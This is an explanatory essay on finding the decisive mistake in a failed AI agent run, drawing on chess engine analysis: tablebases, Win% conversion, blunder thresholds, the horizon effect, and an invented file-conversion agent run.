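# Finding the decisive mistake in an AI agent's run: what chess engine analysis teaches

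## Background: chess engines, agent runs and three meanings of "decisive"

The decisive mistake in a chess game is the move that lost a player the win or draw. Many players now use an engine, a program that plays far better than any human, to find it. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing their results. When an agent fails after sixty steps, someone has to work out which step lost the task. Researchers call this failure attribution. They rarely refer to chess, so the analogy between a chess move and an agent's step comes from outside their field, and parts of it fail. It is still useful because "decisive" is ambiguous in both fields. A move can count as decisive because it gave away a result that perfect play would have kept, because a knowledgeable reader of the game points to it, or because the player had no realistic prospects from then on.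 Those may be three different moves, or three different steps in an agent's run.

### How an engine scores a position

Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers. Its documentation uses minimax search to explain how the engine works. The engine lists the moves available in a position, then the opponent's possible replies, then the replies to those, up to some limit. It gives the position at the end of each sequence a number, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. Then it works back to the current position, assuming that White always picks the move leading to the highest number and Black the move leading to the lowest.

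Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies lead to +300 or −100. After the second, they lead to +40 or +20. The first move is worth −100, because Black will choose the reply that is worse for White. The second is worth +20 for the same reason, and so is the position as a whole, since White can choose the second move. A player who chooses the first move, hoping for +300, loses 120 units.

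Those units are centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means that White is better by about one pawn. The score reflects king safety and piece activity as well as material, and in current versions of Stockfish a neural network produces it. Because the network's output no longer corresponds to a count of pawns, the project has rescaled it so that an advantage of 1.00 pawns now means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 means a nearly certain draw. The project derived these chances from games that Stockfish played against itself, so they apply to play between two equally strong engines. Against a weak opponent, a player may well win from a negative score, according to the documentation.

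An engine can search only to a limited depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one side). To find a checkmate in five moves, it needs depth 9. There are 20 legal moves in the starting position and usually more later on, so a program that examined every sequence could reach a depth of only about 8 to 10, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish searches much deeper by discarding most moves early and following a few, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At depth 50 it considers about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. Because it discards moves, it sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that a complete search would have found much sooner.

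Stockfish outputs only an evaluation and a best move. Chess websites compare the evaluations before and after each move and label the large drops with words such as "blunder". Chess.com's *Blunder* defines the term as a move that significantly harms the player's own position. It adds that stronger players apply the term to smaller inaccuracies, since they know how to exploit them. The label therefore depends partly on who is playing.

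Stockfish plays better than any human, and it is still improving. Stockfish (2026) reports that version 19, released in September, gains up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. But its scores are still estimates, because nobody has solved chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accordingly treats engine scores as precise enough to measure weaker players, but not as the truth. Scores from shallow searches in particular are unreliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier tests in which Stockfish, searching ten half-moves deep, gave different scores to positions that are equivalent by symmetry. Researchers who repeated the tests with deeper searches found the engine much more consistent.

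### What a tablebase adds

When few pieces remain, the exact result is available from a tablebase, a complete table of the correct result (win, draw or loss) for every position with a given small number of pieces. Programmers build it backwards from the checkmates. They mark every position from which one side can force a checkmate, then every position from which that side can force one of the marked positions, and repeat until they find no more. The unmarked positions are draws. A position's best-play value is the result it leads to if both sides always play the best move from then on. An engine's score estimates this value, which a tablebase gives exactly.

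Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, kings included. Lichess' *Op1*, an account of a partial eight-piece table on a free chess site, reports that the table covers only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in practical games. A full eight-piece table is not expected soon. In one famous ending, from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, analysts needed about thirty years to establish convincingly that a single bishop move would have held the draw. The partial table confirms this at once. It also shows that White was winning in an ending that Petrosian and Korchnoi drew in 1976, although the win is tricky to find even with an engine's help. "Winning" here means that White wins if both sides play perfectly, which is a rather poor guide to the result a grandmaster could expect at the board.

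### What an agent's run looks like

The trajectory is the counterpart of the game record. It is the full record of one agent run, listing the task and then each action and its result in order. A step is one action and its result, such as a command to open a file and the text of the file. The trajectory usually also includes the agent's written reasoning (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). Real trajectories are long. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*) recorded an average of 61 steps per run on a standard set of software repair tasks. Huo and colleagues warn that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50.

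An invented run of eight steps shows how the meanings of "decisive" differ. An agent has at most ten steps to convert a club's membership file to a new date format. According to notes beside the file, the old dates put the day first, so 04/03 means 4 March. The percentages, also invented, are how often this same agent would succeed if it continued from a given point many times.

| Step | What the agent does and what comes back | Could perfect play still succeed? | This agent's chance from here |
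|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the task | Yes | 60% |
| 1 | Lists the folder: a data file, the notes, a test | Yes | 60% |
| 2 | Opens the notes and misreads them, taking the dates as month first | Yes | 50% |
| 3 | Prints ten rows; every date in them makes sense either way | Yes | 45% |
| 4 | Writes a conversion script that blanks any date it cannot interpret | Yes | 10% |
| 5 | Tries the script on the ten rows; no error appears | Yes | 10% |
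| 6 | Runs the script on the whole file, overwriting the only copy | No | 0% |
| 7 | Runs the test, which fails: hundreds of dates are missing | No | 0% |
| 8 | Rereads the notes, corrects the script and hands in a file that still lacks those dates | No | 0% |

### Three standards for the decisive step

By the best-play standard, the agent lost the task at step 6. Until then, a perfect player could have reopened the notes, corrected the script and finished within the ten steps. Afterwards, a perfect player could still swap back the days and months that the script had confused, but one member's date, 25 March, had been replaced by an empty cell, and nothing was left to restore it from. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) formalizes this idea with a function R(e), which is 1 if the goal is still reachable from state e of the environment and 0 if it is not. Goal loss occurs at step t when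 R(e) is 1 just before the step and 0 just after it.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, apply much the same standard to agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. They run the correct actions on a fresh database to get the target state, then find the agent's first database change after which those same actions no longer produce that state. This test is slightly narrower than perfect play, since some other sequence of actions might still reach the target. Only 66 of the 596 failed runs contained such a change. Most of the others were what they call omissions, in which the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, and for these they label the stopping point by convention. Something similar happens in chess when a player resigns a winning position. In a game that *Blunder* describes, Francisco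 Vallejo Pons made an unsound rook sacrifice, and his opponent, Jaime Santos Latasa, missed the winning defence and resigned.

A careful reader of the invented run would probably choose step 2, where the agent misread the notes, because everything that went wrong later followed from that. The step that a human or a model marks in this way is a label, and a language model used for labelling is a judge. For *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose failed runs, human annotators marked every failure in a trajectory and then picked the earliest one in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover. Such instructions matter because a reader looking for the most serious mistake instead of the first might well choose step 6, where the agent overwrote a file without keeping a copy.

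*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this choice by having annotators mark three points in each failed coding run: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent no longer recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In the paper's worked example, these are steps 4, 7 and 14. In the run above, they would plausibly be steps 2, 6 and 7. The second mark resembles the best-play standard but is weaker, because recovery may still have been possible after that point even though none was observed.

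The remaining standard picks out step 4, where this particular agent's chance of success falls from 45% to 10%. The agent still had a decent chance after the misreading at step 2, because it would often have come across a date such as 25/03, which cannot have the month first, and gone back to the notes. The rule that blanks such dates removed this evidence before the agent had seen it. Shen and colleagues define a step's prefix value as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from that step with its remaining budget, and they look for the cause of a failure where this value drops. The value is deliberately specific to one agent and one budget. An agent that always rereads the notes before changing a file would have kept a high chance until step 6, and one that never rereads them might have lost most of its chance at step 2.

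None of the three standards selects step 7, where the test failed. Shen and colleagues call such a step a symptom. Restarting the run from there would be too late, because the dates would already be gone.

### Where agent tasks differ from chess

Both chess players see the whole board, and the rules settle exactly what each move does. An agent sees only what it has opened or asked for, and Huo and colleagues add that tools may return noisy or incomplete results. This makes "perfect play" harder to define for an agent. The date 25/03 was in the membership file from the start, but the agent had not looked at that row. We could compare the agent with a player who knows the contents of every file or with one who makes the best use of what the agent had seen so far, a choice that hardly arises in chess.

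Chess also has an opponent, and an engine scores a position on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. In most agent tasks, nobody is trying to exploit a mistake, which is one reason an error can go dozens of steps without consequences. Agent runs are instead subject to chance, because the same agent may act differently each time it is resumed from the same step. The same error can therefore make one run fail and do no harm in another.

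An agent can usually succeed in many ways, too. In the command-line tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, a run passes if the computer's final state satisfies the tests, regardless of the steps taken, and agents correct some of their errors along the way. Sometimes they can even take back an action, which a chess player cannot do. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi sort the actions of 536 software tools into five levels of reversibility. Their experiments with files, databases and web browsers show that recovery depends on whether someone saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. If the agent had copied the membership file at step 5, the same command at step 6 would have been only a nuisance.

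Chess games and agent runs differ most in how they can be checked. A chess analyst has a superhuman engine to evaluate every move and, near the end of the game, a table of exact results. Someone who analyses an agent's run often has only the final test, which scores the whole run but not the individual steps. For some tasks even the whole run is hard to score, because several different answers would be acceptable. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, therefore classifies the prospects of a restored state as demonstrated if an executed route reaches the goal, proven impossible if a certificate rules out every permitted route, and unknown otherwise. A search that finds no route leaves the state in the unknown class. Identifying the exact step at which the goal became unreachable requires a working route just before that step and a proof of impossibility just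 after it. If either is missing, the analyst can at best narrow the answer to a range of steps, and sometimes cannot do even that.

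## The best-play standard: a decisive mistake changes the result

For a chess ending with few pieces, a tablebase can show how to force a result or prove that it can't be forced. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses tablebases to define a blunder exactly. A blunder is a move that worsens the best-play result for the player who makes it, turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

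They decided against using engine scores instead because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the lower-ranked move an error. So they took about 200 million amateur games from a free internet server and about a million games from international tournaments, and picked out every position with at most six pieces. They looked up all the legal moves in a six-piece table and discarded positions in which the player to move was already lost. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

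A position has the same value as its best move, so at least one legal move always preserves the result. Anyone who blunders under this definition therefore had a better move available. A player in a lost position cannot blunder, even by giving away the queen, because the result is already a loss.

Human annotators can follow the same rule without a table if they trust their judgement. In *Twenty-five Annotated Games* (1996), the German grandmaster Robert Hübner gave one question mark to a move that turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and two to a move that turned a win into a loss. He put a question mark in brackets after an obvious inaccuracy that made the player's task much harder. He used no exclamation marks, because he thought they could express only the commentator's excitement. The English grandmaster John Nunn had adopted a similar convention for his books on endings,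 where he could look up the correct result. No table exists for whole games, so Hübner's question marks are only as reliable as his analysis.

### Why judge anyone against perfect play?

The main attraction of the best-play standard is that two analysts with the same tablebase will mark the same moves, whatever they think of the players. Their answer also does not depend on what happened next. A move still counts as a blunder if the opponent fails to notice it, and the player can learn from it. Anyone who looks only for moves that the opponent punished will overlook these blunders. The standard may still seem unfair, since nobody plays perfectly.

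Most players believe that the starting position is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, whoever loses a game must have made at least one decisive mistake, a move that worsened the result. An ugly move that kept the draw is not a decisive mistake, even if commentators disliked it.

A fixed standard is also useful for checking other judges. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, asked language models to comment on chess moves and compared the verdicts with labels computed from Stockfish's evaluations. Of the 265 moves they scored, 41 were bad. Without chess tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, criticised 39 moves, close to the right number, but only 5 of them were bad. These errors would be hard to notice from the fluent commentary alone. With tools that included Stockfish, the model criticised 43 moves, including all 41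 bad ones. This result is less impressive because the model could consult the engine used to produce the labels.

This standard is coarse. Anderson and colleagues describe a player who must choose between two drawing moves, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. Choosing the easier one gives up real winning chances, yet the table treats the two moves as equal. The table also ignores how hard the right move was to find, although in their data the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. A player who misses the only saving move in a very difficult position gets the same mark as one who leaves a rook to be taken. These limits don't matter for finding where the result changed, but they matter a good deal for working out what the player should have done differently.

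### One game, several decisive mistakes

A lost game can contain more than one decisive mistake. The invented game below starts from a drawn position, and every move not listed preserves the result.

| Move | Who errs | Result with best play before | Result with best play after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | White | Draw | Black wins |
| 15 | Black | Black wins | Draw |
| 23 | Black | Draw | White wins |
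| 31 | White | White wins | Draw |
| 38 | White | Draw | Black wins |

Black makes no further mistake and wins. All five moves are blunders by the exact rule, and Hübner would have given each of them one question mark. If a blunder from win to draw or from draw to loss counts as one, and a blunder from win to loss counts as two, then in a game that starts from a drawn position, the loser's total is exactly one higher than the winner's. Here White's total is three and Black's is two.

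Players would usually call move 38 the losing move. Black's mistake at move 15 undid White's at move 12, and White's mistake at move 31 undid Black's at move 23, but Black made no mistake that undid White's at move 38. Move 38 was also White's last chance to save the game without another mistake by Black.

This is still a convention. Move 12 was just as large an error, and the only reason it isn't blamed is that Black replied badly three moves later. Move 31 threw away a win for White. Which move matters depends on whether the player wants to know why they lost (move 38) or why they didn't win (move 31).

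An agent working alone has no opponent whose mistakes could restore a lost position. If the agent can still reach the goal after a step, it could also have reached it before that step, because taking the step was one way to get there. The best-play value of a run can therefore fall from success to failure only once, unless someone outside the run intervenes, such as a colleague who restores a deleted file from a backup. In the membership-file example, it fell at step 6. This is also why Naagarajan and Streif can search for a single fatal database change. In this respect the standard is simpler for agents than for chess players, provided that someone can work out the values.

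### How an engine review works

Most positions in a real game have too many pieces for a tablebase, so chess websites estimate their values with an engine. If the engine scores White's best move at +300 centipawns and White instead plays a move it scores at 0, that move loses 300 centipawns.

The review then converts both scores into chances of winning. Lichess publishes the formula it uses, in which c is the score in centipawns from the player's point of view:

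Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

For c = 0, the expression in the outer brackets is 0 and Win% is 50. For c = 300, the exponential is about 0.331, the fraction is 2/1.331 or 1.502, and Win% comes to 75.1. White's move has therefore cost about 25 points. The same loss of 300 centipawns has very different effects elsewhere on the scale:

| Score before and after | Win% before | Win% after | Points lost |
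|---|---|---|---|
| +900 to +600 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 6.4 |
| +300 to 0 | 75.1 | 50.0 | 25.1 |
| +150 to −150 | 63.5 | 36.5 | 26.9 |
| −600 to −900 | 9.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

A player who is nine pawns ahead and loses three of them is still winning easily, while losing three pawns in an even position is usually decisive. A review based on the raw scores would rate both moves as equally bad, which is the reason for converting centipawns.

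Finally, the review uses a set of thresholds to label each drop, for example as a "mistake" or "blunder", and presents the largest drops as the turning points of the game. *Blunder* explains that a "Key Moments" button on Chess.com takes the player back to such positions to try again.

Hebbar and colleagues compute the drop by subtracting the value of the move played from that of the engine's best move in the same position, while Lichess compares the position before the move with the position after it. With a perfect engine the two methods would agree, because a position is worth as much as its best move. For the same reason, a move can preserve or reduce the player's chances but never raise them, so, as Lichess remarks, good moves do not exist from an engine's point of view.

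But Win% is only partly a best-play measure, because the score in the formula assumes strong play from both sides while the constant 0.00368208 comes from games between humans. In *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), the programmer who fitted the constant explains that he started with the more than 87 million games played on Lichess in June 2022. He kept only those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and had at least eight minutes for the game. After removing abandoned games, losses on time and very short games, he had 75,000 data points, and he chose the constant that fitted them best. Lichess had previously used a hand-drawn curve.

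Engines score much better from a small advantage than these players did. A Lichess forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, notes this difference. With a one-pawn advantage, Stockfish wins half its games against itself and hardly ever loses, so its expected score is about 75% if a draw counts as half a win. The Lichess formula gives 59% for the same advantage. Going from a one-pawn advantage to an equal position therefore lowers the expected score by about 25 percentage points between engines and 9 between strong humans. So the size of a turning point on Lichess depends partly on the results people tend to get, although the underlying engine scores do not.

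### How large a drop is a blunder?

The thresholds in research papers seem to differ from those in the Lichess code. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models as chess players, labels a move a blunder if it loses at least 30 points of Win%, a mistake if it loses at least 20 and an inaccuracy if it loses at least 10. The paper credits these figures to Lichess. Hebbar and colleagues use the same figures and cite the Lichess source code.

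The code contains the numbers 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the version that a user quotes in the forum thread *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, they apply to 2 / (1 + exp(−0.004 × c)) − 1, which is the expression inside the outer brackets of the Win% formula, with the older constant. This expression runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its range of 2 units corresponds to 100 points of Win%, so a drop of 0.3 units is 15 points, not 30. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* gives the replacement function on the same −1 to +1 scale, so the thresholds on the site should be 15, 10 and 5 points.

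Lichess's labels fit the lower thresholds. *Blunders, mistakes, and inaccuracies*, an article on the site's blog, discusses a Black move that raised White's advantage from +2.3 to +4.6, which Lichess marked as a mistake. By the formula, Black lost 14.5 points, which is a mistake and nearly a blunder by the halved thresholds, but only an inaccuracy by the papers' thresholds. Lichess's documentation also calls losing 300 centipawns in an equal position a major blunder. That is a loss of 25 points, which would not be a blunder at all if the threshold were 30. The misreading is easy to make. In another thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, a user who had found the relevant code explained 0.3 as a fall from 80% to 50%.

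The difference is large in practice. The table shows how many centipawns, to the nearest five, a player must lose from a level position to get each label.

| Label | Lichess code, halved reading | Papers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 5 points, 55 centipawns | 10 points, 110 centipawns |
| Mistake | 10 points, 110 centipawns | 20 points, 230 centipawns |
| Blunder | 15 points, 170 centipawns | 30 points, 375 centipawns |

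Kolasani and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and made mistakes on another 8.7%. By Lichess's thresholds, all of those mistakes would also be blunders, so the blunder rate would be at least 40%. Hebbar and colleagues exclude 60 of their 325 positions because they consider the label unreliable when the drop is between 10 and 20 points. Lichess would mark the moves in those positions as mistakes or blunders. Both papers define "blunder" differently from Lichess, but their conclusions don't depend much on this because each paper compares models by a single standard.

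Any threshold for a blunder is a convention. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which trains models to predict human players' moves and errors, counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points. Lichess warns that websites use different formulas, engines and search depths, so the same game can receive different accuracy scores on Lichess and Chess.com.

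Forced checkmates need their own rules because the engine reports them as a number of moves, not in centipawns. According to *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, allowing a forced mate is a blunder on Lichess only if the player was less than about seven pawns behind. The blog article describes an odd result of these rules. Black, short of time, overlooked a free queen and a mate in three, and Lichess marked the move as a blunder although Black was still more than five pawns ahead. That position was almost certainly a win, and if so, Hübner would have given the move a bracketed question mark at most.

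The result can also change without a large drop in the engine's score. Suppose a player in a level game loses 40 centipawns on each of six moves, while the opponent plays perfectly. Each move loses less than 4 percentage points, too few for even the mildest label, but together the six moves take the player from 50% to 29%. If the final position is lost, exactly one of them turned the draw into a loss and the other five did not change the result, so by the exact standard the player did not lose gradually. The engine's scores don't show which move it was. The next section covers how they can point to the wrong one.

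### Turning points without an engine

An engine review finds a turning point only after the evaluation has moved. Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, tries to find it from the arrangement of the pieces alone. He draws a network in which every piece is a node, with an arrow from one piece to another if the first attacks or defends the second. For each piece p he then computes the betweenness centrality g(p), which measures how often the piece lies on the shortest paths between other pieces. A piece with a high value holds the position together, and its capture could set off a chain of exchanges. The fragility of the position is the sum of these values over all the pieces under attack:

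F = Σ g(p) × a(p)

Here a(p) is 1 if the opponent is attacking piece p and 0 if not. A position is therefore fragile when the pieces it depends on most are under attack.

Barthelemy computed F after every half-move of 20,685 games, nearly all played by eleven leading players from Morphy to Carlsen and the rest by Stockfish. Fragility typically peaked around the sixteenth move, about 30% of the way through the game. The most central piece under attack was a pawn in about 60% of the games and a knight in about 20%. On average, fragility rose for about eight moves before the peak and took about fifteen to subside. This pattern hardly varied between players or openings.

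To see whether the peak was a turning point, he compared it with Stockfish's evaluations in 1,000 of the games. Before the peak, the scores averaged about 30 centipawns in White's favour, with a spread of about 70. The large scores that indicate a won or lost game mostly came afterwards.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because every game starts level and most decisive games end with a large advantage. Splitting them anywhere around move 16 would therefore give small scores before the split and larger ones after it. Barthelemy does not compare the peak with other moments in the same phase of the game, such as random moves between the tenth and the twentieth. The evidence would be much stronger if evaluations changed more sharply just after the peak than just after those moves.

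The famous games in the study don't show that fragility locates mistakes either. He took them from a Chess.com list of the ten best games ever played and checked whether fragility peaked at the moves that the list highlights. It did so exactly in only one, the sixteenth game of the 1985 match between Karpov and Kasparov. The peak came one half-move late in Aronian's 2013 game against Anand, and 28 half-moves before the first of the celebrated king moves in Short's 1991 win over Timman. Even a perfect match would not have shown that fragility locates mistakes, because the highlighted moves are brilliancies, not errors. F depends only on the position, so it is the same whether the player finds the right move next or blunders. At best, an analyst can use it to choose which positions to examine first.

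## Where engine analysis blames the wrong move

An engine review can point to the wrong move because the engine has scored a position incorrectly. It can also mislead when every score is correct, because the move that is a mistake under perfect play may not be the one we would fault a human player for. More computing power helps with incorrect scores but does little about the second problem.

### Losses beyond the end of the search

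An engine that searches a fixed number of half-moves takes no account of what happens after them. Hans Berliner named this limitation the horizon effect in 1973. In the invented game below, White makes a mistake at move 24 by taking a pawn with the bishop. Black can trap the bishop but needs until move 30 to capture it, 13 half-moves after the mistake. The table gives the scores before and after each of White's moves, in centipawns from White's point of view.

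| White's move | Search of 7 half-moves | Search of 21 half-moves |
|---|---|---|
| 24 (bishop takes pawn) | +120, then +120 | +20, then −180 |
| 25 | +120, then +120 | −180, then −180 |
| 26 | +120, then +120 | −180, then −180 |
| 27 | +120, then −180 | −180, then −180 |
| 28 | −180, then −180 | −180, then −180 |

The deeper search shows the score dropping at move 24, the losing move. The shallower one counts only the extra pawn until move 27, when the bishop's capture comes within its limit of seven half-moves. A review based on the shallower search would mark move 24 as sound and move 27 as a blunder, although White could no longer save the bishop by then. Its recommended alternative at move 27 would lose the bishop too. With a search of eight half-moves, the drop would appear after Black's move 26. A review that checks only whether players' own moves lowered their scores would then find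 no mistake.

The effect can also make a program recommend bad moves. If White can give up a pawn with check, the check and Black's reply push the loss of the bishop beyond the end of the search. A shallow search may therefore prefer the check, which loses the pawn as well as the bishop. Programmers reduce the problem with quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit in unstable positions, such as those with captures pending. This keeps the program from stopping halfway through an exchange, but the program can still miss a trap made up of quiet moves.

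Fortresses, set-ups that the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite having less material, are harder to deal with. An engine may keep showing a clear advantage for the stronger side because it counts the extra material and its search does not show that the material is useless. If a defender in a drawn position gives up a knight to reach a fortress and the score falls from 0 to −300, Lichess would mark the move as a blunder, although the position is still a draw. If the engine scores a fortress at −600 and the defender wrongly leaves it, the score may fall to −900. That lowers Win% by only about 6 points, although the move loses the game.

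### Ranking champions with a weaker engine

Misjudged positions do less harm when an engine is used to compare players than when it is used to find one losing move. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to rank the world champions by their average loss per move. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first. Crafty had a lower rating than many of the champions, so critics questioned its evaluations, since a supposed error might be a good move that Crafty had misjudged.

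Guid and Bratko replied in 2008, with Aritz Pérez, in *How Trustworthy Is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* They concluded that a stronger program, a deeper search or a larger set of positions would probably not change the ranking, at least among the players with the best scores.

An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose one champion's true average loss is 8 centipawns per move and another's is 12, while the engine's evaluation of any single move is typically off by 50 centipawns in a random direction. Over 10,000 moves, the error in each average shrinks to about half a centipawn (50 divided by the square root of 10,000), so the engine will almost certainly rank the two players correctly. On any one move, the typical error is much larger than the 4-centipawn difference between them.

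Averaging over many games gives a fair ranking of players only if the engine's errors are random. An engine that undervalues sacrifices will rank attacking players too low, however many games it analyses. Players who prefer simple positions also have fewer chances to go wrong, and Guid and Bratko tried to allow for this by measuring how complex the positions were. Averaging doesn't help someone who wants to know which move lost a particular game.

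### When the scores are right and the blame is still doubtful

Even if the engine evaluates every position correctly, a move may lose only because of a reply that hardly any human would find. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine different chess programs, lists several kinds of "invisible moves", good moves that people tend to miss, including retreats, moves at the edge of the board, and quiet moves in positions where a capture or a check looks tempting. Setting a trap that fails only to a quiet retreat loses against best play, but it may be the best practical choice against a human.

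Opponents also miss much simpler things. Miranda, Arana and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish to find 932 errors in 135 games from the Spanish under-8 championship. Opponents failed to exploit 65.3% of them, and 98.7% of those unexploited errors did not lose the game. The second figure is high almost by definition, since the study treats an error as decisive only if it led to the loss. When opponents did exploit an error, blunders lost the game 48.4% of the time and smaller mistakes only 6%. Over the whole sample, about 13% of the errors were decisive, or nearly one per game. An engine review of such a game would typically flag about seven errors, most of them irrelevant to the result.

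The same carelessness gives players real chances in lost positions. If opponents let most errors pass, a losing player can still make the win difficult, and a move that makes it easy loses much of that chance. Yet no move in a lost position counts as a blunder by the exact rule, Win% hardly changes, and an engine that assumes perfect replies gives almost no weight to these chances.

Difficulty also matters when two moves both keep the draw but one leaves a position that is much harder to hold. If the player chooses the harder position and makes a losing mistake ten moves later, the review will mark only the later move. To decide whether the earlier choice is partly to blame, we need to know how likely people are to make a losing mistake in each position.

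### How much of a blunder is due to the position?

Anderson and colleagues measured this with their tablebase data on amateurs and top players. For a position P with n legal moves, of which b are blunders, they define the blunder potential:

β(P) = b / n

This is the probability that a player choosing a legal move at random would blunder. Real players do better than chance, so the researchers fitted a simple model in which a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The predicted blunder rate is then

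γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. With 20 legal moves, of which 15 are blunders, β is 0.75. For amateurs, γ is 0.75 / (15 − 14 × 0.75), or 16.7%. The same calculation for other positions gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.75 | 16.7% | 2.9% |
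| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this model, top players in the most dangerous positions blunder more often than amateurs in fairly safe ones. In the recorded games, too, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, made more errors at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 made at 0.3. Among the amateurs, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

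They then tested which information best predicts whether a player will blunder, using 600,000 amateur decisions chosen so that half were blunders and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Blunder potential alone was 73% accurate, and a fuller set of measures of difficulty was 75% accurate. The ratings of both players gave only 55%, and the time left on the clock gave 53%. Neither improved the prediction when added to the measures of difficulty. The result for top players was similar, at 77%, although that dataset had no clock times.

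These amateurs had only three minutes each for the whole game, yet their blunder rates stayed nearly flat until the last ten seconds or so, when they rose sharply. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because they took longer over positions they found difficult.

Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move accumulates over a game. When the researchers compared decisions in the same position, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. Their evidence is limited to positions with at most six pieces, but it gives a reason to look further back than the blunder itself. If a third of players would go wrong in some position, it makes sense to ask which earlier move led there and whether the player had a safer alternative.

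### The same advantage is worth less to humans

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) compared how well engines and humans convert an advantage. The engine was Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500 and playing against itself, and the humans were Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. The left-hand column shows White's expected score (a win is 1 and a draw is 0.5), which Keren calibrated on the results of engine games. The other columns show the average score White went on to get.

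| Expected score | Engine, from move 15 | Humans, from move 15 | Engine, from move 30 | Humans, from move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Humans scored about 0.08 less than the engine on average, and the gap was widest for large advantages late in the game. Keren attributes the gap to calculation errors and time pressure. If White errs at move 30 and the expected score falls from 0.75 to 0.55, White's average score drops by 0.24 in the engine's games (0.81 − 0.57) but by 0.12 in the human games (0.64 − 0.52). The drop is half as large among humans because they would often have failed to win anyway. The exact ratio is uncertain, since a rating of 1500 may not mean the same strength for Stockfish as for Lichess players.

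Keren's main experiment, which is about cheating, also bears on which moves matter. In games between two copies of the weakened engine, a full-strength engine could replace one White move with its own choice. Without help, White scored 0.515 on average. Replacing a random move made no real difference (0.512). Replacing the first move that fell short of the strong engine's choice by more than a fixed margin raised the score to 0.656.

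The best rule, which reached 0.705, compared two ways the game could continue. In one, the weak player made its own move and both weak players played on without help. In the other, the strong engine made that one move before the weak players played on. The difference measures how much a mistake hurts the player who made it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is a drop in prefix value. The rule also accounted for whether a better moment to intervene was likely to come later, so its improvement over the fixed margin is not due to the different measure alone.

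### Ding against Gukesh, game 14

The last game of the 2024 world championship match shows how much an engine's evaluation can differ from a commentator's. Ding Liren, the defending champion, had White against Gukesh D, with the score tied at 6.5 points each. A draw would have led to a tie-break at faster time limits, in which most analysts favoured Ding.

By move 55 Ding had a rook, a bishop and one pawn against Black's rook, bishop and two pawns. He played 55.Rf2, offering to exchange rooks. After 55...Rxf2 56.Kxf2 Bd5, Ding could not avoid exchanging bishops too, because his was stuck in the corner on a8. He resigned after 57.Bxd5 Kxd5 58.Ke3 Ke5, because Black's extra pawn wins once only kings and pawns remain.

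Hardly anything had happened by an engine's standard before Ding played 55.Rf2. FIDE (2024), the international chess federation, reports that both players were almost 100% accurate after move 14. Chessexpress' *2024 World Chess Championship* (2024), a blog post, notes that the evaluation stayed fairly equal even after Ding entered an ending a pawn down. The Washington Times (2024) calls 55.Rf2 an elementary blunder, made in a level position with plenty of time on the clock. Everyone agrees that this move lost the game.

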